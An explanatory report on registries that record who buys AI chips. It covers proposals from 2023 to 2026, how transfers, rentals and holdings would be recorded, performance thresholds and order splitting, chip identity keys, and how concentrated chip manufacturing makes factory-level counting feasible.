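# Chip buyer registries: recording who buys AI chips, and how concentrated supply affects enforcement

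## What is a chip buyer registry, and what is it for?

A chip buyer registry is a record of who acquires large quantities of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. A public authority, or another body acting on its behalf, keeps the record. Suppose a company orders 10,000 chips for a new data centre. The seller reports the sale, and the authority learns the identity of the buyer, its beneficial owner (the person or parent company that ultimately controls it), and the site where the chips are located. If the company sells 3,000 of the chips to another firm two years later, a second report updates the entry.

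An order of that size would have cost between $100 million and $400 million in 2023, based on a price of $10,000 to $40,000 for each leading chip. Balwit, an employee of the AI developer Anthropic, gave that price range in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, written in a personal capacity. Governments also start to take an interest in a buyer at roughly that order size. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Fist and Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that a laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of AI chips to develop a general-purpose model as capable as the best of its day.

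### From the designer to the cloud customer

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of these calculations. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Others are custom accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units. A good gaming card can calculate at a similar speed, but it exchanges data with other cards much more slowly. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) left gaming cards out of the scheme for that reason, and later proposals have also mostly covered only data-centre chips.

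Training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, takes thousands of chips because a single chip would need centuries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds for that, or roughly 1,600 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about two months if they lost no time waiting for one another. GPT-4 took ten thousand times as much compute (processing capacity) as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another jump of the same size possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would need tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023.

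Several companies handle an AI chip before anyone uses it. A designer, such as Nvidia, designs the chip. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes it on silicon wafers with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and other plants cut the wafers and package the pieces. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes how an Nvidia chip usually reaches its buyer. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, such as Supermicro, which builds it into a complete machine. The machine then goes to an AI laboratory or a cloud provider, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. The buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together, so Nvidia may know those buyers well, but it may know nothing about a buyer who places a small order through three resellers.

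It is not always clear who counts as the "buyer" of an AI chip. Some designers install their chips in their own data centres and rent out access instead of selling them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, observed in 2024 that most of Nvidia's would-be competitors do this. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) also note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development runs on chips that the developer reaches remotely through a cloud provider. The company that pays for the chips, the company that owns the data centre that houses them and the organisation that trains a model on them (the end user) can therefore be different parties in different countries.

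### Licences, customer checks and location checks

Governments and sellers already monitor chips in other ways, which are easily confused with a registry. A smuggling case that the news site The Information uncovered, and that Grunewald and Fist retell, helps show the differences. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, which it could not legally import. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the machines temporarily, in case Nvidia sent an inspector. Some weeks later the machines left for China.

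An export licence is a government's permission for a shipment, and what a government permits can change even when the chips stay the same. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department published a regulation that allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which it had previously banned, according to CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Two months later Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft rule that would have required companies to seek US permission for virtually every AI chip export. The government withdrew the draft, according to a commentary from Fudan University. A licence file shows what officials allowed on a given day, but it does not cover sales inside the exporting country. It also does not show who holds the chips a year later, unless the licence requires later reporting.

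A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's inquiry into who a customer is, who controls it and what the goods are for. In the Malaysian case, a cursory check would have turned up a local company with a working website and a hall full of servers. The findings also stay with the seller, and Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives exporters a reason to find out as little as they can, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. A registry gathers many sellers' findings in one place. An official who can search across sellers might notice that one person is behind five modest purchases, each unremarkable to the firm that made the sale.

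Location verification is a technical test of where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a query and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The test might well have exposed the Malaysian scheme, because the 2,400 chips could not have kept proving that they were outside China. The Center for AI Safety, which defends the method, stresses that it gives only an approximate region. The test also does not identify the owner, so a chip in a permitted country would pass even if it were held by someone not allowed to have it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that it was still going through Congress in April 2026. It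 was still a bill in June, when the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) noted support from US industry.

Other registries list AI systems themselves. Shavit mentions the "algorithm registry" that the Cyberspace Administration of China uses to oversee recommender systems. Such a registry covers software, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file without leaving a trace. People who want to keep track of advanced AI start with the hardware mainly because chips are heavier and more expensive than files and can't be duplicated.

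### What the record is for

Proposals for a registry give three purposes, and they pull the design in different directions.

The most immediate purpose of a registry is to detect diversion, the movement of chips to a user or country other than the declared one. According to the 2023 CNAS paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Without a record of what should be there, an inspector who finds an empty rack cannot tell a theft from a lawful resale. Detecting diversion therefore requires a registry to identify particular chips or batches, and to record the site of each and every transfer. The registry can still tolerate some gaps. The same paper proposes exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer and inspecting trusted cloud companies less often.

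Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from cases reported in the press, and they warn against reading the result as a tally of confirmed cases. The range is too wide to tell us much about how well export controls work, but it does show how little of the smuggling anyone could count.

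A second purpose is to know who could train the largest models. This requires a total for each ultimate owner, added up across subsidiaries and converted into a common unit of compute. Serial numbers hardly matter here. The total has to include domestic sales, since many of the biggest developers are American and a US list of exports would miss what they buy at home. It also has to include chips that a designer makes for its own use. Even a perfect total would leave two gaps. It would not show who rents the chips, so Sastry and colleagues want cloud providers to check their customers and report very large jobs as a complement to any record of ownership. It would also show little about how owners use their chips, since, as Balwit pointed out, a company may own a great many and spread them over dozens of small projects.

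The third and most demanding purpose is to help verify an agreement between rival states to limit large training runs. Each state would want to know how many chips the other had at the start. Shavit argues for a chip directory in this setting. Inspectors would check a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of forbidden training, and the sample would be worthless if the owner kept a second, undeclared stock elsewhere. The count therefore has to begin at the foundry, and the number of chips made must equal the number that have a named owner, are in transit, have been destroyed or are missing. A complete count matters more here than detail about any one buyer, and both sides have to believe the figures, so neither can keep the list alone. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might never locate. A later count could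 not rule out training runs small enough to use only those unlocated chips.

A registry that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another, and much of the disagreement among the proposals comes from their different purposes.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory" in March 2023 as part of a larger system for verifying AI training. The system relied mainly on software built into each chip, which would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later compare these snapshots with the training the owner had declared. They would use the directory to find out which chips existed and who owned them. It would link each chip's unique number to its final owner through a chain of custody starting at the foundry. If unfinished chips went missing, the last holder would be held responsible. Owners would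 report resales and damage. A consortium of governments would have to run the supply-chain monitoring, because no single country could do it for all the others.

Balwit's essay of the same year developed the directory into something closer to an ordinary regulatory programme. Manufacturers already mark their chips with numbers that are fairly hard to remove, so a registry could list each number with its owner, update the entry at every sale, and record when chips break or are retired. Balwit wanted the registry as a basis for supervising AI development. Anyone with a large number of chips would then "preregister" big training runs, probably with the same body, and describe the safety measures in place.

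In an October 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald responded to chip smuggling by asking BIS to pilot a registry of exported AI chips only, with reports when an owner resold, lost or destroyed one. BIS could collect the data by making reporting a condition of a licence that it would normally grant, and could then pick chips at random from the registry for inspection. The plan required neither a treaty nor new chip features, which made it by far the most practical version to date. It was also the narrowest, since a company that bought and kept its chips in the United States would never appear in the registry.

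In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a broader, international registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, which auditors could examine to detect diversion and assign liability for it. The registry would also give policymakers precise information about how much compute various actors held. The nineteen authors disagreed about which of their paper's mechanisms were desirable, and they wrote that anyone setting up such a registry would first have to work out how it might affect privacy, how a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it, and how far it could exempt small buyers.

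In April 2024, Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a study for Convergence Analysis, set out how a registry could work under US law. BIS would require makers to register high-end chips and owners to report transfers. Sales between two companies outside the United States were difficult to cover because Cheng found no precedent for this in US reporting rules. Cheng proposed extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threatening to cut off future supplies to firms that failed to report. Cheng expected allies to object to this as overreach. The proposal left out security features on the chips themselves because they would be hard to build and could probably be bypassed. Cheng thought an executive order was more likely than legislation because Congress was gridlocked.

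By September 2024, Belfield had proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" in four phases, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first phase would introduce unique identifiers for chips and a registry, which reports from only six large companies would be enough to start. The second would add chain of custody and random audits, and the third would add hardware features such as location verification. In the fourth, member states would withhold the most advanced chips from countries that stay outside the system of safeguards.

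The proposals of 2025 and 2026 rely less on the registry and more on the chip itself. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed what they called a leaner version of their own plan. Anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled items, where a foreign party or place is involved, would notify BIS within a month, and BIS would keep the notices in a database. They thought BIS could do this with its existing powers and budget. They also replaced the random inspections proposed in 2023 with location verification by software, because they thought smugglers fool human inspectors too easily. BIS could combine the two measures by asking owners to verify a chip's location when they report a transfer. Only location verification caught on in Congress, through the location bill.

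Work on international agreements goes further than registries alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and cites a plan by Ramiah and others for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries with licences that chips would need in order to run and caps on the number of operations they may perform. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. One estimate Ansari cites is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment. If that is right, a registry is one of the few parts of such a plan that governments could set up soon, because recording who owns chips needs no new hardware.

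### What follows from an entry

A registry does not forbid anything by itself. In the example of the 10,000 chips, the authority receives a report but does not stop the company from getting its chips. Cheng said that the US proposal would create no specific restrictions and would not on its own reduce innovation. Any consequence has to come from another rule. In the CNAS plan of 2023, an owner who could not produce a chip on request might face an investigation, a visit to its premises or a temporary ban on further purchases. In Belfield's scheme, a state outside the safeguards would lose its chip imports.

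Cheng added that a registry would make it easier to adopt later restrictions, such as a limit on how much compute a single organisation may hold. A government could not enforce that limit without knowing how much each organisation holds, so even a company with nothing to hide might have a reason to object to filing the first report.

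## What would the registry record, and which purchases would count?

A chip's record in the registry starts at the factory, before the buyer files its first report. The table follows the earlier example of an order for 10,000 chips through the events that a full registry would record. Here the chips are H100s and the buyer is a cloud company. The published proposals don't specify who should confirm most of these events, so the last column lists whoever is best placed to know.

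| Event | Who reports | What the entry contains | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of 10,000 working chips | Foundry and packaging plant | Each chip's identifier, model and date; number of chips that failed testing | Designer, on receipt |
| First sale, to a server maker | Designer | Both parties and their owners, model, quantity, date | Server maker |
| Installation in 1,250 servers of eight chips each | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | Final buyer, on switching the servers on |
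| Sale to the cloud company | Server maker | Buyer, beneficial owner, site, intended use | Cloud company |
| Rental of 2,000 chips for three months | Cloud company | Customer and its owner, quantity, start and end dates | Customer |
| Resale of 3,000 chips after two years | Cloud company | Identifiers, new owner, new site | New owner |
| Loss of 40 chips during a move | Cloud company | Identifiers, date, last known place | Police or insurer |
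| Destruction of 20 worn-out chips | Cloud company | Identifiers, date, method | Recycling firm |

Chips are hard to count at the factory because a wafer carries dozens of them, some faulty, and nobody knows how many are usable until a plant has tested them. The plant's report therefore has to include the chips that fail. Otherwise the plant could write off good chips as scrap and sell them privately.

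The registry needs a separate entry for installation because, once chips are installed, they are sold as part of whole servers but still replaced individually during repairs. If a technician replaces eight working chips in a server with eight dead ones, the server's serial number stays the same.

The closest existing model for a sale entry is a monthly report that a November 2026 US rule requires for some shipments to American-owned users in Malaysia and four other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product name and code, its performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so an official who found an H100 in a warehouse could not use these reports to work out whose it was.

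Confirmation can also come from someone outside the sale. A rule on exports to China requires an independent testing laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A registry could use the same arrangement for large first sales, when all the chips are still in one place.

### Why the buyer has to confirm

A seller may have a reason to report a sale that never happened, because the report takes the chips off its own entry. A company that wanted 3,000 chips for an undeclared project could claim to have sold them to a firm that knew nothing about the sale. If the entry changes only when the buyer confirms, the seller would need an accomplice to fake a sale. The chips stay in the seller's name until the buyer confirms, so an honest seller will chase a slow buyer. The buyer can also prove that it has the chips by switching them on and reading their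 identities, whereas the seller can't easily prove that it no longer has them.

Confirmation would not have stopped the Malaysian shell company in the smuggling case, because the company would have signed willingly, so the registry still has to establish who owns the buyer. Distributors often don't unpack the servers, but they could sign for sealed boxes using the printed numbers and leave the electronic check to the final owner.

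### Chips, transactions or totals

A registry could keep one record for each chip, each transaction or each owner's total holding. This choice determines which questions an official can answer.

If the registry had a record for each chip, an investigator who found an H100 in Shenzhen could look up its serial number and see who last reported having it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. An ordinary database can hold that many records. Keeping each one correct through years of repairs and moves would be harder.

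A record for each transaction is cheaper, because most of the information is already on the invoice. Grunewald and Fist's 2025 plan, in which owners notify BIS of transfers, is close to this. An official can see who sold how many chips to whom, across all sellers. But if a cloud company sells 3,000 of its 10,000 chips to another company and one of the 10,000 later turns up in the wrong country, the invoices alone will not show which of the two owners it came from.

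In a record of holdings, each owner periodically reports how many chips it has and where they are. This shows most directly who could train a very large model, and it also covers chips that changed hands before the registry existed. But it depends on the owner's word, because a report that leaves out a warehouse can still be internally consistent.

The records are most useful when an official can compare them. After the events in the table, the cloud company should have 10,000 − 3,000 − 40 − 20 = 6,940 chips. If it declares 6,500, then 440 are unaccounted for, and the official could use serial numbers to identify them. This check fails if the company concealed both the purchase and the chips, because the seller's report is then the only evidence.

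A new registry would probably have to start by recording who already owns chips, since millions of them were never registered when they were made. Much of this information is already public. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown parties. Requiring owners to declare their chips would presumably reduce the unknown part, but least among the owners a government would most want to find.

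### Serial numbers and keys

A chip's owner can scrape off its printed serial number, copy the number onto another chip, or read it out to an inspector after the chip has left the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judged that basic serial numbers are not reliable against an adversary.

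The alternative is to give each chip a cryptographic identity. During manufacture, the factory puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip and sends a matching public key to the registry. To check the chip, the registry sends it a random number. The chip uses its private key to produce a signature for that number, and the registry verifies the signature with the public key. A chip with a copied label will fail because it lacks the private key. Replaying an earlier signature won't work either, because the registry sends a different number each time.

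Ansari notes that the H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture, as part of a feature that protects customers' data. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well the H100 protects its key from someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Anyone who extracted the key could load it into another device, which would then pass as the original chip while that chip was elsewhere. A possible remedy is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny accidental variations in the silicon, so that no two chips respond alike. Ansari rates registry systems as achievable in the near term but reports that the security and practicality of these circuits need more research. Scher and Thiergart guessed in 2024, with low confidence, that a secure chip identity was one to three years away.

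Even with a perfectly secure key, a signature proves only which chip produced it, not where the chip is or who owns it. The operator of an empty rack in Malaysia could forward a verification request to the chip in China and pass the signature back. A chip in a crate cannot be checked this way because it is not powered on.

How much this matters depends on who is likely to cheat. Printed numbers would probably be enough for a domestic registry of large companies that have auditors and reputations to protect, but they would not be enough for an agreement between rival states. Sastry and colleagues treat it as an open question how to add a physical identifier to each chip cheaply without damaging the chip, so waiting for the ideal identifier might delay a registry for a long time.

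### Measuring chips by performance

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them says little about what an owner can do with them. US export rules use a common unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 counts the two operations in each step, a multiplication and an addition. Makers usually advertise trillions of operations per second rather than steps, so their figure already includes the 2 and only has to be multiplied by the bit length. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The right figure is the one for "dense" calculations, which include every number in a table. Makers also advertise a speed about twice as high for "sparse" tables, in which half of the numbers are zero and the chip skips them.

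Multiplying by the bit length puts fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on the same scale. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8 bits, so the product is the same. Without the bit length, a threshold is ambiguous. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters that Ansari gives as 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16 bits.

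The November 2026 rule sets its main threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

A threshold counted in chips would allow more unrecorded computing power as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024 as a successor to the H100, is usually rated at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach 12 million. If officials had set the threshold at 758 chips when the H100 was the leading model, a buyer could now stay below it with 757 B200s, which have the combined TPP of about 1,720 H100s.

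TPP doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, which helps with large models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that memory speed and the connections between chips both affect what a cluster can train. They still prefer to use operation counts alone as the trigger, because the other measures are too complicated and variable for a clear rule. They would use those measures for secondary checks.

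### Where to draw the line

The narrowest rule limits which types of chip count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the US criteria, under which a chip may count because of its total performance or performance density, or because its maker markets it for data centres. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because a limit on each chip's total performance alone lets buyers combine many smaller chips into an equally powerful system, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

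An order-size limit exempts small purchases of covered chips from the registry. A seller can apply it using only the invoice, but a buyer can evade it by splitting the order. A limit on a buyer's total holdings is much closer to what a government wants to know, but no single seller can tell when a customer has crossed it.

Officials could check a site's power use without relying on anyone to report a purchase, because electricity suppliers already meter large customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest a separate register of data centres that draw more than 1 megawatt, including sites that have no AI chips yet but could later hold them. They equate 1 megawatt to about 1,000 H100s, but elsewhere they put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which would mean about 770 per megawatt and a limit very close to 12 million TPP. A power limit would include many sites unrelated to AI, since there are probably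 thousands of data centres of that size or larger. It would also allow more compute over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so after three years 1 megawatt would run about four times as much compute. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to have data centres disclose both GPU imports and power use, which would let officials compare the two.

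The proposed thresholds also vary widely. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s and says the limit might have to fall to 8. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The next table converts the main figures at the same price of about $31,000 a chip.

| Limit | H100s | TPP | Cost |
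|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases that CNAS would exempt | 8 or fewer | up to 127,000 | up to $250,000 |
| Clusters in the draft treaty | more than 16 | 253,000 | $500,000 |
| Transfers in Grunewald and Fist's 2025 plan | more than 100 | 1.6 million | $3 million |
| US rule of November 2026 | more than 758 | 12 million | $24 million |
| Site power in Scher and Thiergart | about 1,000 | 16 million | $31 million |

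Much of the disagreement is about whether a registry should track the largest developers or everyone who could reach a given level of capability. Better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A limit of 12 million TPP would have to fall to about 1.3 million, or 84 H100s, in two years to keep covering everyone able to train the same model. But the largest developers benefit from better methods too, so they may well stay ahead. A government that only wanted to watch them could leave the limit alone or even raise it.

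Whichever aim it chooses, a government will have to revise the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose convening an expert panel regularly and giving regulators the power to act on its advice quickly, much as the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote. They would lower the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less compute, and keep a wide safety margin because the tests of performance are imprecise. Lowering the limit is easier if the registry collects reports on smaller orders from the start, because officials can then search existing records rather than go back to sellers for old invoices.

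### One buyer, four orders

Suppose a registry has a limit of 12 million TPP, and a group of companies buys H100s from four sellers over a year. One subsidiary buys 400 in January, a second buys 350 in April, a third buys 300 in July, and the first buys another 250 in November.

The largest of these orders is 6.3 million TPP. The largest annual total for a single subsidiary is 10.3 million, for the first subsidiary, and the largest quarterly total for the whole group is 6.3 million. None of these reaches the limit. Only a running total for the whole group would have shown that its holdings reached 11.9 million TPP after the April order, crossed the limit in July, and came to 20.6 million, or 1,300 H100s, by November.

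An annual total would catch this group but would miss one that bought 650 chips in each of two years. Since chips stay useful for several years, the total has to include every chip the owner holds, regardless of when it was bought.

Someone also has to add up the group's purchases. If sellers report only orders above 12 million TPP, the registry will have no record of the four purchases and can't total them. The group could be required to declare its own total, but the check would then depend on the honesty of the party being checked. It would be better to have sellers report smaller orders too, and to use the higher limit to decide which buyers to examine. With Grunewald and Fist's reporting floor of 100 items, all four orders would be recorded. A buyer could still get 792 H100s through eight orders of 99, so the rule would also need to count repeat orders from one customer towards the floor.

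Adding up a group's chips requires a definition of the group. The US rule refers to a company's ultimate parent, which works for ordinary subsidiaries. It works less well when one person owns several shell companies with no common parent, so a registry also needs the names of beneficial owners. If two firms each own half of a joint venture with 600 chips, a cautious regulator would count all 600 towards each firm's limit, because either might get to use them. The regulator should count them only once when estimating the country's total compute.

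The registry also has to total chips across buildings. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. If the developer can link the sites for a single training run, a limit of 10,000 chips per site would miss the whole operation. They assume, for illustration, that this arrangement costs 30 per cent more than a single site, and think a government set on breaking an agreement would pay the extra. The US rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads. A total by owner is probably more stable, because a software update can change which sites are linked, while a change of owner leaves paperwork.

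### Rented chips, gaming cards and old models

Since most AI developers rent their chips, a record of ownership alone would attribute their capacity to their cloud providers. Recording every rental would be impractical because customers can rent a chip for just an hour. It would be more sensible to record only large or long rentals, measured in chip-hours. For example, renting 2,000 chips for 90 days comes to 4.3 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings as the count approaches a limit. The providers do not look at the customer's data or code. As with the four orders, a customer could split its rentals, taking 600 H100s from each of two providers without triggering a warning from either. A shared registry could add the two rentals together if both providers had correctly identified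 the customer's owner.

Leaving gaming cards out of a registry is easier than justifying their exclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and do not settle whether people could use them to break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone found a way to train large models on pooled gaming cards, as cryptocurrency miners once pooled theirs, a registry's operators would face a bad choice between missing the cards and monitoring people's homes. They add that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt to gather very large numbers of cards. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking only certain chips or certain volumes. A volume threshold could be a compromise, since a shop would not report the sale of a single card but a wholesaler would report an order for 5,000 cards from one buyer.

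The registry would also have to decide when to stop covering older chip models. Dropping a model once it falls behind would save owners a lot of reporting on chips that contribute little, but old chips remain useful in large numbers. Developers are learning to combine different kinds of hardware in one training run, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes how an evader could use this to add older, unregistered chips to newer, registered ones and exceed a compute limit unnoticed.

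A limit set in TPP partly does this automatically. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has roughly a third of the H100's TPP, so 300 A100s add about as much to an owner's total as 100 H100s. The registry could stop requiring reports of small transfers of A100s, but keep their serial numbers on file and have large owners include them in a yearly statement of holdings. Removing a model from the registry completely is harder to undo, because a regulator that changes its mind would have to find all the chips again after thousands of small buyers had resold them without reporting it.

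## Why does a concentrated chip supply make a registry easier to run?

AI chips are much easier to count as they leave the factory than to follow through thousands of small owners, because so few companies make them. In the last quarter of 2025, five designers accounted for almost all of the new AI compute that analysts track, and one foundry, TSMC, made the chips for four of them. Registry proposals rely heavily on this concentration. Belfield's scheme, for example, could start with reports from only six companies. Concentrated supply is a strong reason to think chips can be counted at the factory, but it helps less with tracking them each time they change hands.

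### Shares at each stage

An AI chip needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks right beside the processor and supplies it with data. A plant joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

The next table covers the chip supply chain, from the machines that print the circuits to the owners of finished chips. Epoch AI estimates the foundry share, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the designers' shares. The ownership figure comes from a separate Epoch AI dataset.

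| Stage | Largest companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML | All sales of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Foundries, most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% of output |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, among the three |
| Designers | Nvidia | 65.5% of new compute, late 2025 |
| Server makers | Several, including Dell and Supermicro | Hard to establish |
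| Owners | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of compute, end of 2025 |

Server makers are hard to measure because some hyperscalers assemble their own machines and others buy them complete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers brought in only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so other companies must have assembled most of the rest. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, one direct customer accounted for 22 per cent of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. But a direct customer can be a server maker, distributor, cloud company or AI developer, and the figure does not show which kind this one was.

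### Measuring concentration among designers

The concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest few firms. It is easy to read, but a three-firm ratio of 92 per cent could mean three companies of equal size or one dominant company with two small rivals.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two cases. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000 / *n*. If three memory makers shared the whole HBM market, it would score at least 10,000 / 3 ≈ 3,333, however they divided it. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

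For designers, the best quantity to measure is the compute they add. Voronoi counts in H100 equivalents: a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's. For most chips this gives nearly the same ranking as TPP. The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 were:

| Designer | H100 equivalents | Share (%) | Share squared | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5 | 4,290 | 65.5 |
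| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 | 87.1 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 | 92.1 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 | 97.0 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 8 | 99.9 |

The squared shares add up to about 4,800, and Nvidia contributes nearly nine-tenths of that. Reports from three designers would cover 90 per cent of the new compute in the table, and reports from five would cover 99 per cent.

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that typically span a factor of two, and it describes Amazon's figures as the least certain. Even so, the number of designers needed to cover 90 per cent is fairly robust. If Amazon had sold twice as much as estimated, it would have overtaken AMD, but three designers would still have covered 92 per cent.

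The number of designers needed to cover 99 per cent of new compute is less certain, because the table leaves out small designers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reported that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, of which Huawei made about 812,000. Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2025 is 800,000, so the two counts probably describe the same year. If the other 840,000 chips were each about a third as fast as an H100, like Huawei's older Ascend 910B, they added up to 280,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 2 per cent of the world's new compute that year. The five designers would have covered only 98 per cent. Adding the next three Chinese companies (Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon) would bring the total back to about 99 per cent. Microsoft, Meta and Tesla also design chips that the table omits, so a cautious regulator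 might plan for a dozen reporting firms.

### Few companies to instruct and audit

A regulator that deals with a dozen companies can agree on a reporting format with all of them and place auditors in their offices. Auditing is also cheaper per chip at a large company than at a small one. If 1 per cent of a company's entries are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The same number of checks is enough whether the company sold 30,000 chips or a million. Auditing five designers would therefore take about 1,500 checks per round, while auditing five hundred resellers to the same standard would take 150,000, even if the resellers handled far fewer chips in total.

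The regulator would also need reports from a few companies that don't appear in the table. Google designs the general architecture of its tensor processing units (TPUs), but Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip component data names Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's outside partners. A foundry's report might therefore show a batch of chips going to Broadcom, and the regulator would need Broadcom's report to connect them to Google. This adds some paperwork but doesn't change the argument much.

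A more serious problem, as with the random inspections that Shavit proposed, is that the sample can't include chips that nobody entered.

### Checking sales against memory and packaging

Officials can look for missing chips by comparing the number a company declares with the materials that went into making them. Suppose a chip needs eight memory stacks. The memory makers report delivering a million stacks to the packaging plant, enough for 125,000 chips. The plant reports 115,000 working chips, 4,000 that failed testing, and 16,000 stacks still in storage, enough for another 2,000 chips. That accounts for 121,000 chips, so the plant has to explain what happened to the memory for the other 4,000. It may have damaged some stacks before assembly, but it should have a record of that too.

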